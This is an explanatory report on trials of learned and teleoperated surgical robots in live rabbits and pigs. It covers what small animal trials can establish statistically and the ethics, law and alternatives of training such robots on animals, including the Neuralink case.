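In September 2026, Yee and colleagues in Seoul reported the first live-animal operations in which a learned policy used electrosurgery, which cuts and seals tissue with heat from an electric current. The operations were appendix removals. The policy learned by imitating demonstrations that surgeons recorded without a robot, using ordinary hand-held instruments with a small sensor unit clamped to each shaft outside the body.

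The unit works because a straight instrument in a fixed entry port can only tilt up and down, tilt from side to side, roll, and slide in or out. A motion sensor measures the tilt and roll, and a light-based distance sensor measures the depth. A magnetic sensor on the handle records how far the jaws are open.

#### Choosing among 31 designs

Yee and colleagues first recorded 533 demonstrations, 74 minutes in all, on the appendixes of two dead rabbits. They used scans of a dead rabbit's organs to build a physics simulator. In the simulator, they gave each of 31 policy designs 16 attempts of 15 seconds and counted how often the robot lifted the appendix, brought the second instrument to it and closed the jaws on the tissue. An attempt failed outright if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 millimetres from the point where it should enter the abdomen, because in an animal that would strain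 the abdominal wall.

The team had to measure progress as well as safety, because a policy that does nothing will not strain the tissue. GR00T-H, the model that NVIDIA and others trained on pooled surgical recordings, broke the 10-millimetre limit in only 12% of its attempts, but it never closed the instrument's jaws on the tissue.

Developers often choose between policies by prediction error, the average difference between a policy's proposed movements and a person's movements in recordings set aside for testing. Nelson and colleagues consider it a poor guide, and in this study choosing by it would have meant choosing a worse policy. The clearest example came when the researchers varied how much of the policy's image-recognition network could change during surgical training. The network had already learned to interpret general pictures, and the researchers could freeze all of it or let training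 adjust some of its layers, which are grouped into blocks.

| Blocks that training could adjust | Prediction error | Attempts that broke the 10 mm limit | Attempts that reached and gripped the appendix safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The error fell steadily from the first row to the last, while the share of unsafe attempts rose from 1 in 16 to 11 in 16. This is probably because a network with more freedom to change fits the recordings more closely, including details peculiar to those two rabbits and that camera. The set-aside recordings share these details, so the error on them falls. But when the policy steers the instruments itself, it receives views that no recording contains, and the closer fit doesn't help. Similarly, a policy trained without correcting the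 sensor delays had a lower prediction error than the corrected one but lifted the appendix far less often.

The team chose the design in the second row. Each design had 16 attempts, so luck probably contributed to the best of the 31 scores, and the difference between 81% and the fully frozen version's 44% could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). But the choice held up on hardware, where two robot arms ran the policy on a dead rabbit for about 18 minutes without breaking the limit.

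#### Why dead tissue helped only a little

For the live operations, Yee and colleagues retrained the policy from scratch. A surgeon operated on four anaesthetised rabbits while the sensors recorded, and 849 demonstrations were good enough to keep, totalling about 135 minutes and averaging more than 200 per rabbit. The surgeon rehearsed the cut on each animal with the current off and divided the appendix only in the last attempt, so the policy's training data included at most four real cuts.

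The researchers also tried starting from the policy trained on dead rabbits. This reduced the prediction error from 1.41 to 1.22 when they used only a quarter of the live recordings. It made no difference with half of the recordings, and with all of them the two errors were 1.16 and 1.17.

This is probably because the recordings from dead rabbits teach the general part of the task, such as how the two instruments move together and which way to lift. A policy with only about 200 live recordings has too few to learn this well, so the earlier training helps, but with 400 it can learn this from the live recordings alone. The recordings from dead rabbits can't teach the rest of the task, because the appendixes lay in a training box instead of a breathing abdomen, nobody switched on a current, and the surgeons used a different cutting instrument.

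The experiment by Yee and colleagues doesn't quite establish their conclusion that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. They measured the benefit of live training data by prediction error, which the same study had found misleading. All six versions of the policy passed their other checks, and only the one trained entirely on live recordings went on to operate. They never tested a policy trained only on dead rabbits in a live rabbit. If the conclusion is right, though, every new operation a robot learns could require live animals for training as well as testing, which would make the moral question of animal use larger.

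#### The four operations

The test took place on one day, on four rabbits that had not supplied any recordings. For each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked their position and handed control to the policy. The operation has four phases: approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. The surgeon pressed a key to indicate the current phase to the policy, and could take over at any moment.

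The team had planned for software to recognise the phases from the video. On the dead rabbit, it typically jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds. In the live animals, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. These errors matter because in the simulator, the wrong phase reduced the rate of safe, complete approaches from 81% to 25%. The policy carried out the movements, but the surgeon decided when the robot should start to cut.

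The current would flow only if five conditions held:

- the policy's signal to fire was strong enough
- it had asked to fire twice in a row
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed
- someone had armed the system
- the operator's own safety switch allowed it

In the three completed operations, the policy controlled the instruments for 34, 17 and 15 seconds, and the current flowed for 3.0 to 4.6 seconds. The jaws were closed at every recorded moment of cutting. The shafts stayed within 0.84 millimetres of their entry points, and the robot would have stopped if they had reached the limit of 5 millimetres.

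The fourth operation failed before the policy moved anything. The surgeon handed over the left arm with its joints close to their limits, and a safety program stopped it. The surgeon finished by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the controller rather than the policy. That is fair if the question is whether the policy had learned its task, but a hospital would still count it as a failure of the robot.

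All four rabbits survived the seven days of observation, and the team saw no obvious abnormality in any of them. A surgeon operated on one of the four by hand, so their survival doesn't show whether the robot did better or worse than the surgeon. It does rule out a bleed or burn serious enough to kill a rabbit within days.

### Humanoid robots at the operating table

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues), published in *Nature* in July 2026, reports a trial in which humanoid robots removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. Surgeons steered the robots throughout. The team used the Unitree G1, a general-purpose robot that anyone can buy, and built mounts that let it hold keyhole instruments designed for human hands. A surgeon at a console watched the endoscope picture in a headset and moved hand controls, and software calculated the robot's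 wrist movements.

Surgeons teleoperated the robots, so the trial tested the hardware and doesn't show whether a robot can learn surgery. The aim was to find out whether a cheap, general-purpose humanoid could do the job of a da Vinci, which needs more space and costs far more. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* gives the robots' weight as 60 pounds, against about 1,800 for a specialised system.

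A da Vinci's mechanical design keeps each instrument's entry point still. The humanoid has to do this by calculation, after locating the ports with a camera in its head. In the pigs, the ports moved as the animals breathed, and the robot's base drifted slightly. The team had to set up or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. Users also reported that the robot lacked strength and range of movement and sometimes overheated.

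The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second. Practice probably explains some of the improvement, but with one surgeon and two pigs, nobody can separate its effect from differences between the animals. In the second operation, some bile spilled and the liver bled where the gallbladder had been attached, and the team dealt with both. No clip applier fitted the robot, so people closed the cystic duct and artery with ordinary keyhole instruments. SRT-H had learned to do this step itself on dead tissue. Four users rated the system's readiness for the clinic at 2.5 out of 5 on average. The paper describes no follow-up of the pigs after surgery.

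The university's announcement presents the results more favourably than the paper does. It describes two robots working side by side in the second operation, whereas Liang and colleagues write that a second robot held the camera and tissue for a short time in the first operation, and that a person did most of the assisting in both. In the announcement, one of the surgeons calls the humanoid just as precise as a specialised surgical robot. Clinical robots are accurate to about 1 millimetre. In bench tests, the humanoid's instrument tip followed straight lines to within about 1.3 millimetres but strayed by about 10 millimetres when tracing a circle 8 centimetres across.

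The Seoul group has also run a hardware trial. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) built a control console for about 5,500 dollars. After 18 minutes of practice in a simulator, a veterinarian used it to remove a pig's gallbladder, and the pig showed no abnormal signs in the following week. A report that a robot operated on a live pig may therefore describe a machine that made no decisions of its own, though such trials can still supply demonstrations for training.

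### What a handful of operations can establish

A robot's success rate in a trial is only an estimate of its true rate, the rate it would achieve over thousands of similar operations. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval. The lower end is the true rate at which a result this good or better would happen in only one trial in 40, and the upper end is the true rate at which a result this bad or worse would be equally rare.

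For eight successes in eight attempts, the lower end is 63%, the rate *p* for which *p*⁸ = 0.025. For three successes in four attempts, the lower end is 19%, the solution of 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.025, where the first term is the chance of exactly three successes and the second is the chance of four. The upper end is 99%, the solution of 1 − *p*⁴ = 0.025.

| Trial | Completed | True rates compatible with the result |
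|---|---|---|
| SRT-H, clipping and cutting on dead pigs' gallbladders | 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% |
| STAR, joining bowel in live pigs (2022) | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Learned policy, appendix removal in live rabbits | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |
| Teleoperated humanoid, gallbladder removal in live pigs | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |

These intervals allow only for chance, and they hold only if the next animals, surgeon and day are like those in the trial. The four rabbit operations took place on one day with one set-up, so they probably resemble each other more than four operations in different hospitals would. The Hong Kong team's live-animal test can't go into the table because CUHK did not announce how many attempts it took.

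The answer also depends on what counts as success. STAR finished all four joints with a human supervisor, who made 29 corrections. If the robot worked alone, with a 66% chance of placing each stitch correctly and every stitch independent, it would complete a joint of 21 stitches without an error less than once in 5,000 attempts.

Counting stitches instead of animals makes a trial look bigger than it is. The 86 stitches in the STAR trial came from four pigs, and the proportion needing correction ranged from 17% in the first pig to 46% in the third. Stitches in the same animal tend to succeed or fail together, because a swollen bowel or badly placed port can affect them all. Similarly, the 849 rabbit demonstrations show only four appendixes.

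#### Rare injuries

Small trials provide the least information about the rare injuries that matter most. To find the highest plausible injury rate *p* after *n* operations without an injury, statisticians set the chance of that result, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equal to 5%. The solution is roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. This approximation is too rough for 4 operations, where the exact calculation allows a true rate of up to 53%. After 100 operations without an injury, the limit is about 3%.

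Surgeons usually put the risk of injuring the main bile duct in a keyhole gallbladder removal at around 0.3%. A robot would have to complete about 1,000 operations without causing this injury before its makers could say, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher than that. A single injury would raise the number to about 1,600. In a trial of eight operations, a robot with a 0.3% injury rate would have a 98% chance of causing no injury, but a robot with a 5% rate would still have about a two-in-three chance.

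Showing that a robot is as safe as a surgeon is even harder, because both injury rates are uncertain. If the robot caused bile duct injuries in 0.6% of operations and surgeons in 0.3%, a trial would need, by the standard calculation, about 7,800 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody will run a trial that large in pigs, so evidence on rare injuries has to come from patients, with a surgeon ready to intervene.

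Animal trials are much better at catching common failures than rare ones. A robot that failed half the time would have only a 6% chance of completing four operations out of four. A small trial can therefore screen out a bad robot, although it can't distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

### How the animals differ from patients

Even 1,000 flawless operations on pigs would not show that a robot would do as well on people, because the pigs in these trials are not like most people who need surgery. The four pigs that STAR operated on in the 2022 trial weighed between 32.7 and 35.5 kilograms, and the surgeon's pig weighed 30. A farm pig reaches that weight at about three months, so these animals were still growing, and growing animals heal well.

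The animals were also young and healthy, so policies trained and tested on them have not been exposed to the disease, scarring and obesity found in many patients. People have their gallbladders removed because of gallstones or inflammation, which can thicken the tissue until the duct is hard to find. An inflamed human appendix may be swollen, stuck to the bowel around it or already burst, whereas Yee and colleagues trained and tested their appendix-removal policy on normal ones. Patients who have had earlier operations often have bands of scar tissue that fix organs in unusual places. In obese patients, fat covers the ducts and vessels surgeons need to see.

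According to Saeidi and colleagues, whether a joint in the bowel holds depends partly on the tissue's blood supply and contamination, and on the spacing and tension of the stitches. A healthy young pig usually has a good blood supply and little contamination, so the stitches are the main thing that can go wrong. In a patient with cancer or a blocked bowel, a perfectly sewn joint may still leak. The four pigs are also too few to tell us much about how often leaks occur. If each animal had a 20% risk of a leak, there would still be a 41% chance that all four would avoid one.

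None of the animals had a tumour. A robot that removes a cancer has to find the tumour's edge and cut outside it without taking too much healthy tissue. Operating on a healthy organ can't test this, or whether the cancer comes back.

Animal anatomy also differs from human anatomy. A pig's large bowel winds into a spiral coil, and a rabbit's appendix is a long pouch, far larger relative to its body than a person's. Movements that a policy learned on an animal can't simply carry over to a patient. Animals bred for research may also vary less than patients do, and much of the skill of surgery lies in recognising unusual anatomy before cutting it.

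Researchers also watch the animals only briefly, for one week in the rabbit and STAR pig trials. A week is long enough for a large bleed or a burst surgical join to become apparent, but scar tissue that narrows a bowel or bile duct often takes weeks or months to form. Longer studies are possible, but they cost more and keep the animals in the laboratory for longer. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, accepts the STAR results as successful but notes that they apply to one task and need further validation.

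### What only a living body reveals

Surgical robots are tested on live animals because some things, most importantly bleeding, happen in no other test before patients. On a dead organ, a badly sealed artery looks much like a well-sealed one, because no blood is pushing against the seal. In a live animal, a bad seal leaks within seconds, and the blood covers what the robot's cameras need to see. The liver bleeding in the humanoid trial could not have happened on the bench, where the same robot had been moving rubber rings.

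A living body also moves. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, lists breathing, bowel contractions and the similar look of neighbouring organs among the difficulties of operating in one. Engineers can imitate breathing by moving a phantom up and down, as the STAR team did. The fall from 83% to 66% shows how much that imitation left out, and nobody had planned to simulate most of the causes the team found, such as leaking gas and swollen tissue.

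Electrosurgery also heats the tissue around the cut, which may look sound at the end of an operation but die over the following days and open a hole in the bowel. Detecting this requires keeping the animal alive after surgery, which is the strongest reason for the week of observation after the rabbit operations. Dead tissue also heats differently, because it has no flowing blood to carry some of the heat away. For both reasons, a policy that decides when to apply current should probably be tested on living animals before it is used on patients.

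Live trials also reveal failures in how people and machines work together. In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over an arm near the limits of its joints, which nobody had planned to test. The safety program stopped the arm, and the surgeon was able to finish the operation. The phase-recognition software had already failed on a dead rabbit, and the live operations confirmed that it did not work properly with a new endoscope. Engineers can fix faults like these after seeing them once, without knowing how often they would occur.

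## Is it right to train surgical robots on animals in large numbers?

Each live-animal trial so far has used only a few animals, but training takes much more material than a trial. Yee and colleagues concluded from their work on rabbits that a policy for operating on live tissue has to be trained on live tissue. If other groups applied that conclusion to every operation a robot might learn, they could use a great many animals.

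### How many animals would training take?

The Seoul team recorded operations on four live rabbits and kept 135 minutes of demonstrations, about 34 minutes per animal. The pooled collection Open-H-Embodiment holds 499 hours of operations on people. Recording 499 hours from rabbits at the same rate would take about 890 animals (499 × 60 ÷ 33.75 = 887).

Nobody has proposed doing this. The figures in the table are illustrations, and each depends mainly on the assumption beside it.

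| Goal | Main assumption | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Record 499 hours of operations | 34 usable minutes per rabbit | about 890 |
| Record 499 hours of operations | 2 usable hours per rabbit | about 250 |
| Teach a robot 100 operations | 4 rabbits for training and 4 for testing each time, as in Seoul | 800 |
| Rule out a disaster rate of 1 in 1,000 | One operation per animal, with no disasters | about 3,000 |
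| Practise a million bowel stitches | 21 stitches per joint, 10 joints per pig | about 4,800 |
| Practise a million real cuts through an appendix | One cut per rabbit | 1,000,000 |

The last two figures differ so much because a pig has metres of bowel to sew, while a rabbit has one appendix, which a surgeon can divide only once. The Seoul surgeon mostly avoided this limit by rehearsing the cut with the current off, and the policy still completed three operations. If robots can usually learn a cut from rehearsals, training them won't take a million animals.

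Testing could use more animals than training. Retraining changes a policy, so a cautious developer would have to repeat the 3,000 test operations for each new version. Learning by trial and error on live animals would use far more. The simulator CRESSim-Neo could run a million 20-second attempts in about 19 hours, but the same number of attempts on live rabbits would use a million animals if each attempt ended in a cut.

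APHIS, the agency that inspects American animal laboratories, counted 108,741 rabbits and 43,494 pigs for the 2025 fiscal year in its *Annual Report Summary* (2026). Another 890 rabbits would add less than 1% to the rabbit count. A million would exceed the total for all species, which was 751,355, down 3% from the year before. The count leaves out some farm animals, as well as the rats and mice bred for research, which American animal welfare law doesn't cover. NAVS, a group that campaigns against animal experiments, got a higher total of 830,136, mainly because it counted more birds and farm animals.

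### The moral arguments

#### Do animals have rights that rule this out?

The philosopher Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that nobody may treat an animal as a mere resource, whatever other people gain from it. He reasoned that rights can't depend on the ability to reason or keep promises, because people who lack those abilities still have rights. He thought rights belong to any "subject-of-a-life", a being with desires, memories and a welfare that can go better or worse. Rabbits and pigs fit this description. On his view, it was wrong to operate on even four rabbits to train a robot, and neither a larger benefit nor better anaesthesia would make it right.

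Another American philosopher, Carl Cohen, replied to arguments of this kind in *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (1986). He held that rights are claims that moral agents make against one another. A rabbit can't make or respect such claims, so in his view it has no rights, although people still have a duty not to cause it needless pain. Babies and people with severe brain damage can't make claims either, but Cohen answered that they have rights because they belong to a kind of being that normally can. His critics asked why an individual should gain a right from an ability that only others of its kind have. Experiments can't settle this disagreement over whether moral status depends on the individual or the kind.

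Regan accepted that a person's death is usually a greater loss than an animal's. If a lifeboat would sink unless someone threw out either a person or a dog, he thought it should be the dog, even if saving the person meant throwing out a million dogs. Critics thought this concession could justify medical research. Regan disagreed, because everyone in the lifeboat is already in danger, whereas a laboratory puts a healthy animal in danger for the sake of others. Training a robot is like the laboratory case, since the rabbits are safe until someone buys them for the training.

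#### Does the benefit outweigh the suffering?

Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, reached a less absolute conclusion in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that equal suffering counts equally regardless of species, so an experiment is justified only if its benefits outweigh the harm. If experimenters would be unwilling to use a human with a similar mental capacity, he thought, they were showing bias by giving the animal's suffering too little weight.

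Defenders of animal surgery point out that the animal is unconscious, which is a good answer to the charge of cruelty during the operation but doesn't cover transport, caging or pain after the animal wakes. A team recording operations for training can avoid that pain by killing the animal before it regains consciousness, but a team testing whether a wound heals has to let it wake. Large-scale training might therefore cause less suffering per animal than small healing trials do, while killing many more animals. Regan considers even a painless death a serious harm. Singer thinks that depends on whether the animal has wishes about its own future, which is hard to judge in a rabbit.

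The harm to animals has to be weighed against the benefit to patients. Suppose that a robot trained on 890 rabbits reduced bile duct injuries in gallbladder removals from 0.3% to 0.2%. If it performed all 700,000 removals in the United States each year, it would spare 700 patients a year from this injury. If the project had a one-in-100 chance of producing such a robot, it would be expected to spare 70 patients over ten years, at about 13 rabbits per patient. Training on a million animals would raise that to about 14,000 animals per patient, which many people who would accept 13 would reject.

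This calculation overstates the benefit of training on rabbits. It should count only the improvement over what the robot could have learned from other material. If recordings of human patients would train it equally well, the rabbits add nothing, and on Singer's view using them would be wrong even in small numbers. The case for mass training on animals therefore depends on how good the alternatives are.

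#### Do the results carry over to people?

Pandora Pound, Shah Ebrahim and colleagues asked in *Where is the evidence that animal research benefits humans?* (2004) why so few researchers had checked whether it does. Three years later, Pablo Perel and colleagues compared animal experiments with clinical trials for six treatments and found that the results agreed for only three. If an animal experiment doesn't predict what happens in people, it has little benefit to justify the harm to the animals.

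Those six treatments were drugs, whose effects depend on body chemistry that varies between species. Surgery is more mechanical, and a cut artery bleeds in a pig as it does in a person. Animal operations are therefore better for finding a robot's faults than for predicting how often it will injure patients.

The objection applies more strongly to training, because a policy learns the shape of the organs it practises on, and a rabbit's appendix looks little like a person's. Yee and colleagues argue that practice on dead rabbits can't replace practice on live ones. If the difference between dead and live rabbits matters that much, the difference between a healthy rabbit and a sick person should matter more. By their reasoning, it would be better to record operations on patients than to record more operations on rabbits.

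#### Does scale make it worse?

*Normalising the Unthinkable* (2015), a report from the Oxford Centre for Animal Ethics edited by Andrew and Clair Linzey, argues that institutions can make harm to animals seem normal. A team that operates on four rabbits has to think about each one, but a company that needs 50 a week has contracts with breeders, schedules, and staff whose jobs depend on the supply. These make it harder to stop when a better method appears.

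A defender can reply that a wrong is no worse for each animal when others suffer it too, and that a large, permanent centre can afford better vets and housing than a small laboratory. Both points are fair. But the Linzeys worry about how people behave under routine and commercial pressure, so their argument needs evidence from a company that has worked at that scale, and Neuralink's record provides some.

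The other common defence is that far more pigs die for food. American slaughterhouses kill about 130 million pigs a year, roughly 3,000 for every pig in the country's laboratories, and few of them die under the care of a vet. The comparison shows that someone who eats pork can't consistently object to a pig's death in a training laboratory. It doesn't show that either death is right, and it doesn't answer Regan or Singer, who both condemned factory farming. It also supports using organs from pigs already killed for meat.

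### Replacement, reduction and refinement

Most laboratories accept, at least officially, three principles from William Russell and Rex Burch's *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959). *Replacement* means using material that can't feel instead of conscious animals. *Reduction* means using fewer animals to get the same information. *Refinement* means causing less pain and distress to the animals that scientists still use.

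For robots, replacement can mean simulation, phantoms or dead tissue. The Seoul team chose its design after 496 attempts in a simulator, which would have taken 496 animals if each had ended with a cut in a live rabbit. Russell and Burch also recognised a weaker form, "relative replacement", which includes operating on an anaesthetised animal that never wakes. By that definition, recording training data from live rabbits could count as replacement, although someone who objects to killing the animals would be unlikely to agree.

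To reduce the number of animals they use, developers can start by wasting less data. Yee and colleagues made 1,003 recordings and discarded 154, mostly because of sensor faults or because they didn't show the operation. They released the rest, so other groups can train on them without using new animals. But a trial still needs enough animals to support a decision, or they will have died for very little. Developers can decide beforehand what result would stop a trial early, and then add animals in small groups until they have an answer.

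Refinement covers pain relief, good housing, a surgeon ready to take over, and limits that stop the robot before it tears tissue. It can conflict with reduction. Rehearsing more than 200 times on each rabbit kept the number of animals low but must have lengthened the time each one spent under anaesthetic. The extra time does little harm to an animal that never wakes, but it adds risk for one that has to recover.

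### What the law allows

In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act requires a laboratory to have an animal care committee that reviews experiments before they start. The committee must include a vet and at least one member with no connection to the laboratory. Researchers must justify the species and number of animals and look for alternatives to painful procedures. Levy (2022) points out in *Musk's Neuralink faces federal probe, employee backlash over animal tests* that the rules don't cap the number of animals. The rules also don't explicitly require the committee to weigh the harm against the benefit, so a well-explained plan to use 890 rabbits could pass.

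European Union Directive 2010/63 is stricter. Researchers may not use live animals where a satisfactory method without them exists. A public authority must approve each project and judge whether the expected outcome justifies the harm to the animals. The directive describes this harm as suffering, pain and distress, without mentioning death. It puts operations on animals that never wake in a separate severity class, "non-recovery". Large numbers of painless training operations might therefore weigh less in the authority's assessment than a smaller trial in which the animals recover. The directive also allows the use of live animals to teach people vocational skills, including surgery.

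Britain has restricted the use of live animals for surgical practice since 1876, when Parliament banned experiments on them to gain manual skill. Under the present Act, passed in 1986, the Home Office has made an exception for microsurgery on anaesthetised rodents that never wake. British surgeons otherwise learn on models, dead tissue and, under supervision, patients, though some military surgeons have gone to Denmark to operate on wounded pigs. The restriction was written for human trainees. A company could instead apply to use animals for research on a new device, and if the Home Office agreed, its robot could practise on live pigs in Britain, which surgeons can't do.

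Several governments moved in 2025 and 2026 to reduce animal testing, but hardly any of their measures apply to surgical robots. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to phase out animal tests for antibody drugs and some other medicines, and its September 2026 rule on computer models does not cover devices either. The British government's strategy of November 2025 sets dated targets mainly for tests of drugs and chemicals. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, has said that it will favour methods without animals. That could affect university robot projects that depend on its grants, but not companies that pay for their own work. Nelson and colleagues call animal trials a necessary step before any part of their system could be used in people.

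### The Neuralink case

Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk co-founded, makes an implant that lets paralysed people control a computer with brain activity. Its electrodes sit on threads a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, which are too flexible to enter the brain without support, so the company built a surgical robot to insert them with a fine needle. *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019) describes 19 operations in which the robot inserted an average of 87.1% of the threads. The company was testing the system in rats at the time. The software could insert the threads automatically, but the surgeon kept control and adjusted positions to miss small blood vessels.

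People improved the robot, the implant and the operation by trying them repeatedly on animals, but the robot did not learn from the animals the way a policy does. The case is the best-documented example of what happens when a company developing a surgical machine uses animals in large numbers.

#### The numbers and the complaints

Levy, a Reuters reporter, estimated from company records and interviews that Neuralink had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018, including more than 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys. Her sources called the figure rough because the company didn't keep exact totals. The number alone isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since researchers commonly kill animals at the end of a study to examine their tissue.

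The complaints from Neuralink's own staff are more telling. Levy identified four experiments, on 86 pigs and two monkeys, that human errors had spoiled. In one, staff put implants of the wrong size into 25 of 60 pigs, and the company repeated the study with 36 sheep. In two other pigs, surgeons attached the device to the wrong vertebra. The 88 animals are about 6% of the estimated total but could be nearly a third of the larger animals. Employees blamed pressure from Musk to work faster. They wanted to change one thing at a time and learn from each study before starting the next, but the company ran tests in quick succession and repeated the ones that failed.

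Levy contrasts Neuralink with its rival Synchron, which had killed about 80 sheep and received permission for human trials earlier. Synchron's implant had less ambitious goals, which weakens the comparison. The figure of 80 also comes from published studies, which might omit some animals, while the Neuralink figure comes from inside the company.

#### Neuralink's defence

Neuralink had already responded, in February 2022, to an earlier complaint about its work at the University of California, Davis (Kahn and Vanian, 2022, *Musk brain-chip company Neuralink admits to killing 8 monkeys in experiments*). The company wrote that it had operated first on dead animals, then on anaesthetised animals that were never woken, and only then on animals that had to recover. Two of the eight monkeys were killed on planned dates. Vets advised killing the other six, four because of suspected infections, one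 after a complication with a surgical glue and one after a connector came loose. Neuralink said it responded by changing its surgical methods and designing an implant that sits entirely under the skin.

Neuralink also described large enclosures, a varied diet and retirement to a sanctuary for some monkeys. It gave its monkeys 200 square feet of floor, when the law required 6 for an animal of 10 to 15 kilograms. Employees told Levy that in some ways Neuralink treated its animals better than other laboratories did. By Russell and Burch's principles, the company did well on part of refinement but badly on reduction.

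Neuralink's claim that all new devices must be tested on animals before human trials is too broad, since many lower-risk devices reach patients without such tests. The claim is more reasonable for a brain implant. Neuralink also changed the design after the infections, so the animal tests revealed a danger that might otherwise have harmed people. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, the campaign group behind the complaint, replied that Neuralink's statement ignored the monkeys' prolonged suffering.

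#### What officials found

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) enforces the Animal Welfare Act. In 2022 its inspector general opened an investigation of Neuralink at a federal prosecutor's request. The investigation also covered the department's own supervision of the company, according to Reuters' *Probe of Musk's Neuralink to scrutinize long-criticized U.S animal welfare regulator* (2022).

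The department's inspectors visited both Neuralink sites in January 2023 and found no animal welfare breaches. The agriculture secretary told Congress that the only known violation was in 2019, when a surgeon sealed holes in a monkey's skull with a product the animal care committee hadn't approved. *Regulator says found no animal welfare breaches at Musk firm* (Taylor, 2023) explains that Neuralink reported the violation itself, so under the policy at the time it wasn't cited and the violation was left out of public inspection reports. Members of Congress were concerned that the committee was filled with company insiders who stood to gain from Neuralink's success, but the secretary answered that the committee met the legal requirements.

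The FDA, which checks whether animal data are reliable, inspected Neuralink's laboratories in June 2023, a few weeks after allowing human trials. *FDA finds problems at animal lab run by Musk’s brain implant company* (Taylor, 2024) reports that at the California site, seven instruments used in one study had no calibration records and quality staff hadn't signed off a final report. Reuters' *US FDA cited animal lab at Musk’s Neuralink for ‘objectionable conditions’* (2024) reports that the agency left the company to correct the problems voluntarily and found nothing that undermined the device's safety.

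In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the inspector general, Phyllis Fong, while the Neuralink investigation was still open, according to Reuters' *USDA inspector general escorted out of her office after defying White House* (2025). Musk had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump, but the administration fired 17 inspectors general at once, so Neuralink may not have been the reason. Her successor, John Walk, took office in January 2026, and the investigation doesn't appear to have produced any public findings.

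BreederCheck's *Neuralink*, a third-party copy of USDA records, lists 15 inspections of Neuralink's California site up to February 2026 and no violations. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people now have the company's implant, and that in November 2026 the company announced FDA approval for a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell the device.

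The clean inspections don't refute the staff complaints, because inspectors check cages, care and paperwork against the rules, and no rule forbids an experiment that better planning would have made unnecessary. The case supports the Linzeys' worry to the extent that commercial haste wasted animals at a company that inspectors found to be almost entirely within the law. A robot company that had to buy hundreds of animals for each new version of its software would be under similar pressure.

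### Can developers do without live animals?

#### Organs from slaughterhouses

Pigs killed for meat can supply organs without any extra deaths. American slaughterhouses kill a million pigs about every three days, so robots could in principle make even a million real cuts through gallbladder ducts. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, trained on 34 pig organs from a supplier. Someone who rejects meat may still object to paying the industry, although buying a gallbladder is unlikely to affect how many pigs farmers raise.

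The organs' main defect is that they don't bleed. Laboratories can partly correct this by *perfusion*, pumping blood or a coloured liquid through the vessels under pressure. A badly placed clip then leaks at once, and the flow carries away some heat, much as in a living body. But perfused organs don't heal, and the pumped liquid may not clot as blood does in the body.

#### Perfused human bodies

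Surgeons can perfuse donated human bodies in the same way. In 2002, Emad Aboud and colleagues described a version for training neurosurgeons, with pulsing liquid in the arteries and steady pressure in the veins. These bodies have human anatomy, often with the scars, fat and diseased vessels that young pigs lack. They would be better than pigs for the final practice of a robot that has to find a human bile duct. But they are scarce, and each structure can be cut only once per body, so they suit testing better than collecting thousands of demonstrations.

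#### Operations that patients need anyway

Surgeons in the United States cut through a million cystic ducts in less than 18 months when removing gallbladders. If hospitals recorded even a small share of these operations, including the instruments' movements, developers would have data on more real cuts than any animal laboratory could provide, and the data would come from human patients with the disease. The 499 hours in Open-H-Embodiment show that such recording is possible.

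Yee and colleagues' sensor unit could extend this to surgery without a robot. It leaves the part of the instrument that enters the patient untouched, sends data wirelessly and runs for about 20 hours on a charge. The team used it on rabbits, but the principle isn't specific to them. A hospital would have to show that the unit doesn't hinder the surgeon or compromise sterility, and patients would have to consent to the recording. Because patients, unlike rabbits, can refuse, this source of data also avoids Regan's objection.

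Policies benefit greatly from recordings of surgeons recovering from mistakes, but no surgeon may misplace an instrument in a patient on purpose to make one. Researchers can make these recordings on dead organs, as they did for SRT-H, and perfused organs could add recoveries from bleeding. Combining these with recordings of patients would cover most of what a policy needs to learn, although nobody has yet trained a policy this way and compared it with one trained on live animals. Until someone does, the claim that robots must train on live animals rests mainly on one comparison in the rabbit study, which the team judged by prediction error and other checks against recordings, not by live operations.

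Live animals are harder to replace in testing, because only a living body shows whether a burn will open a hole in the bowel three days later. Someone who weighs harm against benefit could accept using a few dozen animals for this, if the trial is large enough to inform a decision and the robot has already passed every test on perfused tissue. Regan would not accept even those. His position would require developers to go straight from dead tissue to consenting patients, with a surgeon in control of the first operations, which is roughly how British surgeons already learn.

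## How can anyone tell whether an operation worked when cancer may return years later?

Researchers can't use healthy animals to test whether a robot's operation cures cancer, because the animals have no cancer that could return. They can implant tumours in animals to study a single mechanism, such as whether gas in the abdomen helps loose cancer cells take hold. But these tumours can grow in a few weeks, so they are a poor guide to what happens in people, whose cancers develop over years and who may also have radiotherapy and drugs.

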